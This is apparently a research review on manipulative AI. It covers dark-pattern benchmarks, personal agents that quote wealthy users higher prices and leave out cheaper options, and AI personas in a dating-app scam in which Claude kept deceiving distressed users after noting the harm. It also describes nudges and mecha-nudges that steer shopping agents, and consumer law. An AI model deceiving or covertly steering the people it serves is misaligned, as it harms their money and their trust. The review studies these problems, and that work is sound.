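### Benchmarks for manipulative chatbots

*DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for six kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. It is a benchmark, so every model gets the same prompts and its replies are scored in the same way. The researchers defined each pattern, wrote prompts designed to provoke it and had language models write more in the same style. They then sent all 660 prompts to 14 models and used language models to look for dark patterns in the replies.

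The benchmark gives every model the same prompts, which makes it useful for comparing models. Because those prompts are meant to provoke dark patterns, the results are less useful for estimating how often ordinary users meet them. Each prompt is also scored from a single exchange, so the benchmark does not test whether a chatbot can build trust or wear someone down over a longer conversation.

*CogManip* (2026) extends this kind of test to conversations with several turns. It covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o plays the human user and also judges whether the tested model behaved manipulatively. The longer format can reveal tactics that depend on what the user said earlier. But because GPT-4o fills both roles, the simulated user and the judge may miss the same tactics.

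A benchmark score from either design is better understood as a measure of how readily a model produces certain kinds of message, because neither design measures influence on people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, and in their experiments the number of manipulative cues poorly predicted whether people did so.

A company could run the same benchmark before and after training on its users' behaviour to get some evidence of whether the training had caused a change. An unchanged score would not be very reassuring, though, because standard tests often missed what Williams and colleagues' chatbots had learned.

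### A catalogue of chatbot designs

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, covers whole products, including their buttons, default settings and payment screens. The researchers selected 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots from existing lists in research on other technologies, and illustrated many of them with news reports or their own chatbot conversations. They warn that a chatbot may reply differently on another occasion, so the examples show that a pattern can occur, not how common it is.

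Designers clearly created some of the examples. When ChatGPT suggested that a user take a break after a long session, the option to keep chatting was a large black button, while the option to stop was a small line of text reading "This was helpful". Replika rewarded people for logging in every day. Other examples came from the model's own output. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it promised not to tell a soul, although company staff may be able to read conversations. Probably nobody at Meta wrote that promise for the chatbot to use.

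Joshi and colleagues count both kinds, because they define dark patterns by their effect on the user. They argue that a chatbot can produce dark patterns without any designer intending it, since its replies depend on training data, reward signals and instructions as well as the interface. They add that differences between products suggest companies' choices still matter. Because the definition is based on effects, an entry in the catalogue does not show whether optimisation, deliberate design or imitation of human writing produced the pattern.

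Some of the labels are also harsh. Joshi and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude extracted personal data when the chatbots responded to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions. The researchers call ChatGPT's offer to help interpret a medical report "safety blackmail", although it advised the user to leave out her name and ID number. A good human adviser might ask for the same information. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can be helpful, and their concern is stronger when a company keeps the answers or uses them for something else.

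The catalogue lists possible behaviours as well as observed ones. For example, Joshi and colleagues had not seen a chatbot make people pay to keep their conversation history, and had no evidence that companies were targeting users at vulnerable moments. The catalogue is therefore mainly useful to auditors as a list of things to look for.

### Personal agents and the wealth of their users

The chatbots in these tests mostly talk to people, but a personal agent can also search, choose and buy for them. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Et Tu, Brute?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies already let people connect their email, calendars and financial accounts to AI agents and delegate decisions such as booking travel or choosing insurance. Such agents are therefore easy to get, but this does not show how many people let one spend their money.

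An agent that works for the buyer should have no reason to favour expensive products. Priyanshu and colleagues tested whether models favour them anyway by giving 13 models identical requests from fictional users with different personal circumstances. The models recommended flights, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes from fixed lists of 200 options each. A typical request was "I have a meeting in Chicago".

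Priyanshu and colleagues created 32 users, all called Alex, by combining two versions of each of five characteristics: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once, so the wealthy and poor groups had the same mix of the other four characteristics. Depending on the test, the agent could look up these details in a profile or infer them from the user's emails. It then recommended five options. The researchers averaged the prices of these options and subtracted the average for poor users from the average for wealthy ones.

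Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every type of purchase for which they gave reliable results. The gaps for five of the models, when the agents could look up the full profile, were:

| Model | Flight | Insurance per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

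Agents with personal information about users recommended flights that were, on average, $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor users than those recommended by agents without it. For insurance, the recommendations were $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poor users. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore came from steering wealthy users towards expensive options, not from finding cheaper ones for poor users.

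Because the users made identical requests and chose from the same list, the personal information must have caused the difference. Blocking the financial details confirmed this, as the gaps for flights fell from $74–$198 to about $10–$20. Blocking other details did not reliably help. With the user's job blocked, for instance, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month.

The agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase. With access to the whole inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as with the profile. For some models, the gap was larger when they could open only two emails than when they had the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 after two emails and $91 with the full inbox, probably because it nearly always opened the two financial emails first and, with a limit of two, read nothing else that could weaken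 their effect.

### Good service or bad advice

A more expensive recommendation isn't necessarily a worse one. A wealthy traveller may want a direct flight in business class and be annoyed by an agent that offers only the cheapest seats. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their main test cannot show whether the users would have been worse off. They therefore also had the users ask for the cheapest option, which makes it much harder to defend a more expensive recommendation as what the user wanted.

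Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights costing an average of $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. So the model with the largest gap in the main test mostly followed a clear instruction, and one of the three models for which the paper gives these prices failed severely. Each average price covers five recommendations, so even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would average more than $91, the price of the cheapest ticket. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

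When the agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users who had asked for cheap ones, they rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against other factors. Most presented the expensive option without saying that a cheaper one existed. This makes the influence hard to notice, since users see only their own recommendations and not what a poorer user making the same request would be shown.

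The study does not show that the models learned to sell. Nobody rewarded them for higher prices or trained them on purchases, and no shop gave them instructions. They may have picked up the idea from ordinary text that wealthy people buy expensive things, or learned in training that replies tailored to the user get better ratings. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it, so giving an agent personal data does not inevitably produce this behaviour. The users and inventories were fictional, and each test involved a single request. An agent that remembers its user for months might learn that she is thrifty, or might form an even firmer view of what she can afford.

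### Auditing a product from outside

Priyanshu and colleagues tested agents that they had set up themselves, with their own tools and neutral instructions, rather than finished consumer products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping advice works in a similar way, with researchers writing the queries and sending them directly to the model instead of through the apps that shoppers use. A company's instructions, memory features and advertising deals could make the finished product behave better or worse than the model alone.

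Operators usually keep their chatbots' instructions secret. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies chatbots that have been instructed to steer customers. It reports that chatbots from outside suppliers already run on more than 10,000 websites, many of them for customer service. A customer or auditor who visits a site can read the chatbot's fluent advice but can't see the goal behind it. The paper therefore treats auditing as a classification problem, in which the auditor judges from the replies alone whether the chatbot has a hidden goal. The test data come from 15 models whose instructions the researchers controlled, which let them check the auditor's answers.

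Correctly identifying how a system treats customers would only partly explain why it does so. An auditor might find that an insurance chatbot pushes anxious customers towards the most expensive policy, for example by posing as customers who differ only in how worried they sound. The operator may have instructed the chatbot to do this, or may have trained it to increase sales and never checked what it said to them. To find out which, the auditor would need the chatbot's instructions, the reward it was trained on and earlier versions of the model, all of which the operator holds.

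## Reported and tested adversarial uses

Sometimes an investigator doesn't have to guess at the intention behind a manipulative system, because somebody plainly set out to deceive people and used AI to do it. These adversaries fall into three groups:

- An operator can give its own assistant an objective that works against the people who use it.
- An outsider can use AI to write to the public, for example through fake social media accounts or as part of a scam.
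- A seller can influence the personal agent that shops for someone, and so influence what she buys.

Investigators have documented many outsiders but few operators. The evidence about sellers comes mostly from experiments.

### A network of dating apps

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based app studio was using its Claude models to play fake people on more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what the software could not, such as appear on live video. These people also sent some messages suggested by another AI model. Users bought coins to refill a quota that messages used up.

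The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated, and the studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect it. No single conversation revealed the scheme, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the false advertising and the charges were in other parts of the business. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued the role-play.

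### Telling an adversary from a salesman

An operator with a conflict of interest is not necessarily an adversary, since every shop wants its customers to spend more. A real shop might describe the chatbots' behaviour in the bookshop experiment as a promotion.

A better test is whether the plan would still make money if customers understood it. A dating app would lose most of the users looking for a partner if it admitted that most of its matches were software. A shop that admitted it earned more on its own brand of shoes would probably sell nearly as many. Outsiders would find this test hard to apply, because only the operator can change what customers learn and count the sales. The result may also be ambiguous, because customers who keep buying after a disclosure, as many did in the bookshop, may not mind the plan or may not have understood it.

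Whether an instruction is adversarial also depends on where it is used. "Recommend the premium plan" is ordinary selling on a company's own website, where customers expect a sales pitch, but in an app that presents itself as an independent adviser, it makes the assistant work against its user. Anthropic could be confident about the dating apps because it also had documents showing that the studio had designed them to hide features from app-store reviewers. A retailer that tells its chatbot to mention the extended warranty has nothing to hide from a reviewer, so an investigator would find no evidence of concealment, even if the warranty weren't worth buying.

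### The AI accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known case of an outsider using AI on the public was an academic experiment. A University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025, used dozens of accounts, and had researchers review the comments before posting them. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers emailed them afterwards.

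Some of the accounts invented a life story to support their argument. A moderator told Retraction Watch that accounts had falsely claimed to be a black man and a survivor of sexual assault (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Notebookcheck reports that one claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The moderators also accused the researchers of changing the experiment without permission. They said the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the team switched to arguments personalised to the individual, and the bots had access to personal attributes of the people they were answering.

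Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes the company's plans for legal action. The university said its ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not legally binding. The moderators filed a complaint and opposed publication, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

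The case is good evidence that AI accounts with invented identities can take part in a well-moderated forum for months, but poor evidence of how persuasive they were, because other researchers have no published results to check. Members of r/changemyview also volunteer to have their minds changed, so even a reliable success rate would not apply to people who hadn't asked for an argument. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving people who had not consented.

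### Scams

Most other outsiders want money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia and very likely run from Cambodia. Paid advertisements for a fake dating service led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate, and pressed the men to make larger and larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

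A second group, also very likely in Cambodia, approached people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and as the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, offered to recover the money and charged fees in advance. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, but also to forge documents such as a lawyer's membership card. The FBI has issued a public alert about this scam, which its officials warned targets vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

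The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) reports that Google sued a larger network, Outsider Enterprise, in New York on 12 June 2026. Google alleges that the group used its Gemini model to defraud hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that it sent 2.5 million text messages with links to 9,000 fake websites over two weeks in May. Google put the losses in the millions of dollars but could not give an exact figure. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts linked to operations in the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran romance, fake investment and bogus police scams.

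The FBI put total losses from cybercrime in 2025 at roughly $21 billion, of which it tied $893 million, or about 4%, to AI. The AI figure could easily be too low, because victims often can't tell that a model wrote the messages they received. It also doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, since a gang that translates its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen the same money with a human translator, only more slowly.

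### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns try to change what people believe about politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to six. The campaigns below come from Anthropic's September report, OpenAI's October report *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, and two Chinese-linked groups of accounts that OpenAI banned in June.

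| Campaign (all reported in 2026) | Main means of spreading it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| French advertising agency's political articles | About 70 fake news sites and several hundred accounts on X | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | 2 |
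| Iranian comments on social media | Fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian articles about the US and Iran | Around a dozen real news outlets | 4 |
| Russian material for the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | 4 |
| Russian campaign against Ukraine in Latin America | A fake think tank with real employees | 5 |

The campaigns with the widest reach spread their messages through real outlets or real people. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified got little response. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, which spread much further than its comments. OpenAI found a similar difference within a single batch of AI-written posts from a Russian network, where some posts received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably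 because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular.

The Latin American campaign was the first OpenAI had placed in category five. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that local staff interviewed regional experts and wrote reports for the think tank, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it. Politicians in several countries commented publicly as a result. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI found AI had made both the Russian and the Iranian campaigns more efficient and fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

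A category-five rating means that a campaign entered public debate, not that it changed anyone's vote. None of these ratings is based on measurements of what readers believed before and after seeing the campaign's content.

### Automated writing and automated learning

In almost all the reported cases, scammers and propagandists use software to save time writing messages, rather than an optimising system that tests tactics on people and learns which ones work. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, when *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) concluded that these groups "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster.

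The more automated cases also followed human plans. The dating personas took users through a fixed sequence of stages set by the studio. In the Indonesian scam, daily reports listed the final payment the gang hoped to take from each victim, but the scammers calculated those amounts themselves. The Malaysian election platform came closer to a learning system. It profiled voters in all 222 constituencies, and its dashboards recorded the views and likes that its fake accounts produced. An optimising system would need such feedback, but Anthropic does not describe any software that used it to rewrite messages.

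Anthropic's clearest example of a closed loop targeted software rather than people. A Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, then rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Security products can be tested any number of times, with immediate results. Learning from people is slower and riskier, because a person may take weeks to send money and may block the sender after one bad message.

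Testing which style of conversation gets more people to pay is still feasible for anyone with enough targets. If about a tenth of the dating apps' 25,000 users paid for coins, the studio could usually detect a difference of about one percentage point in the share who paid by giving half of all users one style and half another. An AI company might not notice such a test, because the studio could count payments and choose between styles in its own software and send the model only requests for text. The shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody is doing this.

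### Defaults and suggestions aimed at agents

A seller may not have to persuade a shopper who leaves the purchase to a personal agent. Agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users even when nobody was trying to influence the agents. Several experiments have tested how agents respond when someone arranges a page to influence them.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of prizes worth different numbers of points. The contents are hidden at first, and the player loses points for each number they reveal. In half the games, the player could immediately accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total, so it was usually a good choice, though not always the best.

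| Average points | No default | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned fewer than the 150 points expected from choosing at random, because it spent points revealing far too much. With a default, it did slightly better than people and came close to the best possible score of 183.6. All four models in the table earned exactly the same amount when they had a default, as would be expected if they always accepted it.

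Accepting the default helped the models in this experiment because the experimenters had chosen a helpful one. On a shopping site the seller chooses the defaults, so an agent that accepts them all will also accept insurance the seller has preselected. Cherep and colleagues found that the models were also more sensitive than people to suggestions and highlighted information. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of how people had played, changed their choices but did not remove the problem. The models tested are now old, and they were reading a table of text rather than looking at an online shop.

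### How reasoning changes an agent's weak points

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested whether newer models that reason at length before acting are harder to nudge. The agents operated a website through its screen, as a person does. They used six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 3,600 agents bought one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery, making 21,600 choices in all. Some agents saw no nudge, some saw a default, and some saw a social-influence nudge, which appealed to what other people do. The agents ran with either no reasoning or a high level of it.

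Defaults and social influence both shifted the agents' choices. More reasoning made agents less susceptible to defaults, mainly in the larger models, but more susceptible to social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues relate this to the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, reflective one, and that different nudges work on each.

A simpler explanation is also possible: popularity is some evidence that a product is good, while pre-selection is not. An agent that looks harder for reasons will therefore ignore pre-selection and give weight to popularity. That is sensible if the popularity is real, but a seller can fake it. A shopper who makes her agent reason more to protect herself may only make it less vulnerable to pre-selection and more vulnerable to false claims of popularity. The study used an imitation shop and a few simple nudges,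 so it can't show how often this would cost real shoppers money.

### People who supervise agents

Users can take the obvious precaution of watching what their agents do. Tran's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* describes how researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere tested this on websites they had filled with dark patterns. When agents used the sites alone, they made mistakes such as automatically agreeing to terms and privacy policies. The researchers then asked people to do common tasks, such as buying groceries. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched a recording of an agent and could pause it to object or let it continue.

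People fell for dark patterns more often when they supervised an agent than when they did the tasks themselves. The researchers attribute this to supervisors looking only at the path the agent had taken. For example, a supervisor who sees the agent press "accept" on a cookie form has little reason to look for an option to refuse, which she might have noticed if she had filled in the form herself.

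The recordings probably made supervision harder than it would be in practice, since participants were watching somebody else's purchase and could not take over. Still, the result suggests that an agent and its user don't work as two independent checks. If each would miss half of the traps on a site when working alone, independent checks would let only a quarter past both. More could get through if the user mostly sees what the agent has already chosen to look at.

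### Mecha-nudges

Sellers may already be adapting to AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. For example, adding the words "high customer satisfaction" to a listing might have little effect on a human buyer who can read the reviews, but a large effect on a shopping agent. Unlike a hidden command that takes over an agent, a mecha-nudge leaves the agent with all its options, and the agent can ignore it. The definition doesn't require intent, so a seller who copies a successful rival can produce a mecha-nudge by accident.

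To look for mecha-nudges, Frey and Ethayarajh measured how well the text of a listing predicts an agent's decision. Write X for the text and Y for the decision to select the product or pass. The usable information in the text is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is how uncertain a predictive model is about the decision without the text, and H(Y | X) is how uncertain it is with the text. If agents select half of all products, the first term is one bit. A listing that makes the decision certain therefore provides one bit, and a listing that is no help provides none. A seller who wants to mecha-nudge tries to raise this number for machines without lowering the equivalent number for people by more than a small amount.

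Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained a smaller model to predict its decisions. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 held 0.645 bits of usable information about those decisions. Later listings held 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the largest increase possible. For people, the change was −0.015 bits, which was not statistically significant.

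Several checks make some ordinary explanations for the change less likely. When Frey and Ethayarajh had a language model reword old listings, the information rose by only 0.018 bits, so the popularity of AI writing tools can't account for most of the change. Over the same period, there was no change in descriptions of medicines, which follow a standard template, or in listings for art and books, whose buyers tend to dislike AI.

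The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers were adapting to AI shoppers. The amount of information jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could not yet browse live listings and sellers had little reason to write for it. It then declined, and rose again after a version that could search the web came out in late 2024. Adaptation could explain the second rise, but not the first unless many sellers expected agents to matter sooner than they did.

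The measure also captures how predictable an agent's decision is, whether or not the agent buys. The word "junk" makes the decision more predictable because the agent reliably passes on the product. Among recent listings, an extra bit of information was associated with 81.9% more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only 15.5% more once Frey and Ethayarajh accounted for differences between sellers and the age of the listing. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits would correspond to only about 2% more reviews. This is the first large study to suggest that shops are changing to suit machines, but it doesn't show that any seller meant to steer an agent or that any shopper ended up with a worse product.

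### Which cases come to light

Two kinds of selection distort reports of scams and influence campaigns in opposite directions. Companies are more likely to catch careless groups, which makes adversaries as a whole look clumsy. But companies also tend to publish the most striking cases they find. Anthropic says that its published cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't tell from these reports how common manipulation is or how much of it succeeds.

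An AI company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, as part of an effort involving hundreds of staff and AI models run on the group's own computers. OpenAI would have known much less if the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that had returned after OpenAI first exposed it a year earlier, and that was also using other companies' tools to make videos.

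Adversaries' own reports of success are unreliable. The Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had had no part in them, and the Malaysian platform's view counts came from its own dashboards. People who sell influence want to impress customers, so these claims are probably too high. But many campaigns reached few people partly because they were caught. Anthropic often sees an operation while it is still being set up, and it banned several before they could build an audience.

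Companies have commercial reasons to publish reports about misuse they caught and stopped, though the reports do include some failures, such as Claude's behaviour in the dating apps. More importantly, the reports cover only accounts that broke the company's rules. A lawful retailer whose chatbot steers anxious customers to the most expensive insurance would not normally appear in one, even if the chatbot talked to more people in a week than the dating personas did.

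## Laws, warnings and technical safeguards, and how well they work

A retailer has to obey consumer law even if its chatbot breaks none of its AI supplier's rules, and the EU also has a specific ban on manipulative AI. But lawmakers wrote many of these rules for human designers, and most warning tools look for tactics that people have already described. A safeguard against an optimising system has to work even when the system has found the tactic itself, uses it only on some people and may replace it next month. A pre-ticked insurance box on a travel site is easier to deal with than a subscription app's assistant that has learned to discourage cancellation only among users who tend to give in.

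### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are illegal whatever their purpose, and manipulation comes first. The ban took effect in February 2025, the same month as the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
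2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines say that the ban covers manipulative techniques no human intended, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude them. They say that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its answers. A system can meet the third condition through its effect alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces this to amendments from the European Parliament, which extended a ban that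 had originally covered only systems intended to change behaviour. EU law therefore avoids much of the philosophical dispute about whether software can have intentions.

The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a system that repeats whatever raises its objective. Under the behavioural notion of intent that Franklin and colleagues favour, the cancellation assistant's behaviour is not incidental, because the assistant discourages only the people on whom discouragement works.

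The fourth condition excludes far more cases. Regulators can consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible, but the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. If an assistant persuades a million people to pay for one more month at €10, they lose €10 million between them, but probably none of them suffers significant harm. The European Commission also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

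The ban is better suited to severe cases. One example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water until they become seriously ill. A provider that had failed to take suitable precautions would be liable even if it did not intend the harm. The ban might also cover a companion app that makes an isolated person emotionally dependent.

Franklin and colleagues warned of another gap in a draft of the Act, which covered distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. A system could therefore change what someone wants now and profit much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour. The guidelines narrow the gap by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, and by applying the ban however long the harm takes to appear. An investigator would still have to connect, for example, a purchase in December with messages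 from the previous March.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not weaken any rule already in force, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that it also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. These cover intimate images made without consent and material showing child sexual abuse, so the ban on manipulation is unchanged.

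### Interface rules and consumer law in Europe

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. A practice can breach the ban without causing significant harm. But the ban applies only to services that publish material from their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, and it excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair trading or data protection. Its scope includes X's feed, but not an airline's own website or most subscription apps.

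The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to every business that sells to consumers in the EU. It prohibits practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, including keeping a contract. The European Commission notes that a regulator does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and that even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision.

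The average consumer is an awkward standard for judging a system that treats people differently. An average subscriber who tries to cancel may get a polite goodbye, while the system pressures others to stay. If a business targets a particular group, the law considers an average member of that group, but a learning system's targets may share only a tendency to hesitate before typing. The guidelines on the AI Act's ban let regulators consider the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

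### The CMA's report on AI agents

Britain has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The relevant part came into force on 6 April 2025, according to *Case study 8* from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, published a report on AI agents in March 2026.

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" to its user. It says the risk of manipulative design is greater where agents optimise for engagement or for conversion, the share of customers who buy. Detailed personalisation could also make it harder for consumers to notice that they are being steered. These are predictions, since the CMA found that most agents still worked within narrow limits and often asked users to confirm their actions.

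In the CMA's view, consumer law is concerned with the effect on people's decisions, so an AI agent that steers, pressures or misleads them in ways that harm their economic interests is probably breaking it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA can fine businesses that break the law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. *Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm TLT, concludes that it makes no difference whether the pressure comes from code, prompts or "optimisation logic". Holding the business responsible removes much of the "responsibility gap" that worries philosophers, at least for deciding who pays.

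Under the guidance, businesses should also test agents before launch, for example with A/B tests, then monitor them and correct problems quickly. Whether an A/B test protects customers depends on what the business measures. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o favoured the flattering version, and a test that counted only retained subscribers would favour an assistant that discourages cancellation. The business would also need to count complaints, refunds and customers who tried to cancel twice.

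### The Amazon settlement

The United States has no general federal law against dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly uses a ban on unfair or deceptive practices and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Under that Act, a company that sells subscriptions online must disclose the terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC treats a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, so the million subscribers who each lost €10 would count for more in an American case than under Article 5.

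In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC lawsuit over its Prime subscription. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and deliberately made it difficult to cancel, through a process that staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process as easy to use as the sign-up.

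The case shows that existing law can be enforced against dark patterns on a very large scale, but it relied on evidence that a learning system might not leave. The FTC could show a court a fixed series of pages and internal messages in which employees discussed the problem. The cancellation assistant has no fixed pages, and its operator's staff may never have discussed discouraging cancellations. Such evidence matters because the FTC can win civil penalties under the subscription law only if the company knew that its conduct was unlawful or the circumstances imply that it knew. But regulators can demand information before they sue. Also in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from engagement.

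### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version came into force. In its explanation of the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission says that the current directive predates personalisation and the data economy.

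The proposal would replace that directive and extend a ban much like Article 25 to every business that sells to consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), an overview by an Irish law firm, describes several provisions that bear on learned tactics:

- Courts and authorities could order a business to disclose evidence about how its interface is designed and what effect it has.
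- Subscriptions would need a clearly labelled function for ending the contract.
- The European Commission could add practices to the list of those that are always illegal, and could itself fine large companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases that affect most of the EU.
- Users could switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including streaks and simulated relationships.

Some members of the European Parliament consider an option to switch off addictive features too weak. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes one who objects that an "off" switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. A socialist group wants these features to be off unless the user turns them on. Research on defaults supports their concern.

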